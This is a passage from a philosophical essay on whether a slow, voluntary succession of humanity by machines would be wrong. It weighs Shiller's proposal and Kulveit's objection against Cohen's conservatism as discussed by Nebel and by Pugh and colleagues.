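The presumption protects people who are alive now, and most of the reasons for it don't justify protecting the human species forever. A slow, voluntary succession like the one Derek Shiller proposes wouldn't violate anyone's rights. The permanence of succession and our ignorance about the machines would matter less as people learned more about them.

Kulveit would disagree, since he says that people today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here. But it is hard to see how we could wrong people who will never exist, and couples decide not to have children without asking their ancestors. His objection is stronger against a generation that makes the choice for everyone, including those who still want grandchildren.

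Cohen's conservatism may apply for longer, because Nebel includes cultures and institutions among the things worth preserving, and humanity might be one of them. Pugh and colleagues doubt this because the humans who exist now are particular people, and it is unclear how the argument could cover those who haven't been born.

Even if it does, it allows for change. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without necessarily staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without losing its identity. They call this kind of change organic, and say that adding a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would not be, even if it were built gradually. A succession might count as organic if machines grew up in human families and kept human languages, music and jokes going as the human population shrank.

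Cohen imagined a man who replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes until much of him is artificial. He called this "a ghastly scenario". Pugh and colleagues are less sure that it is, and the man was making these changes to himself.
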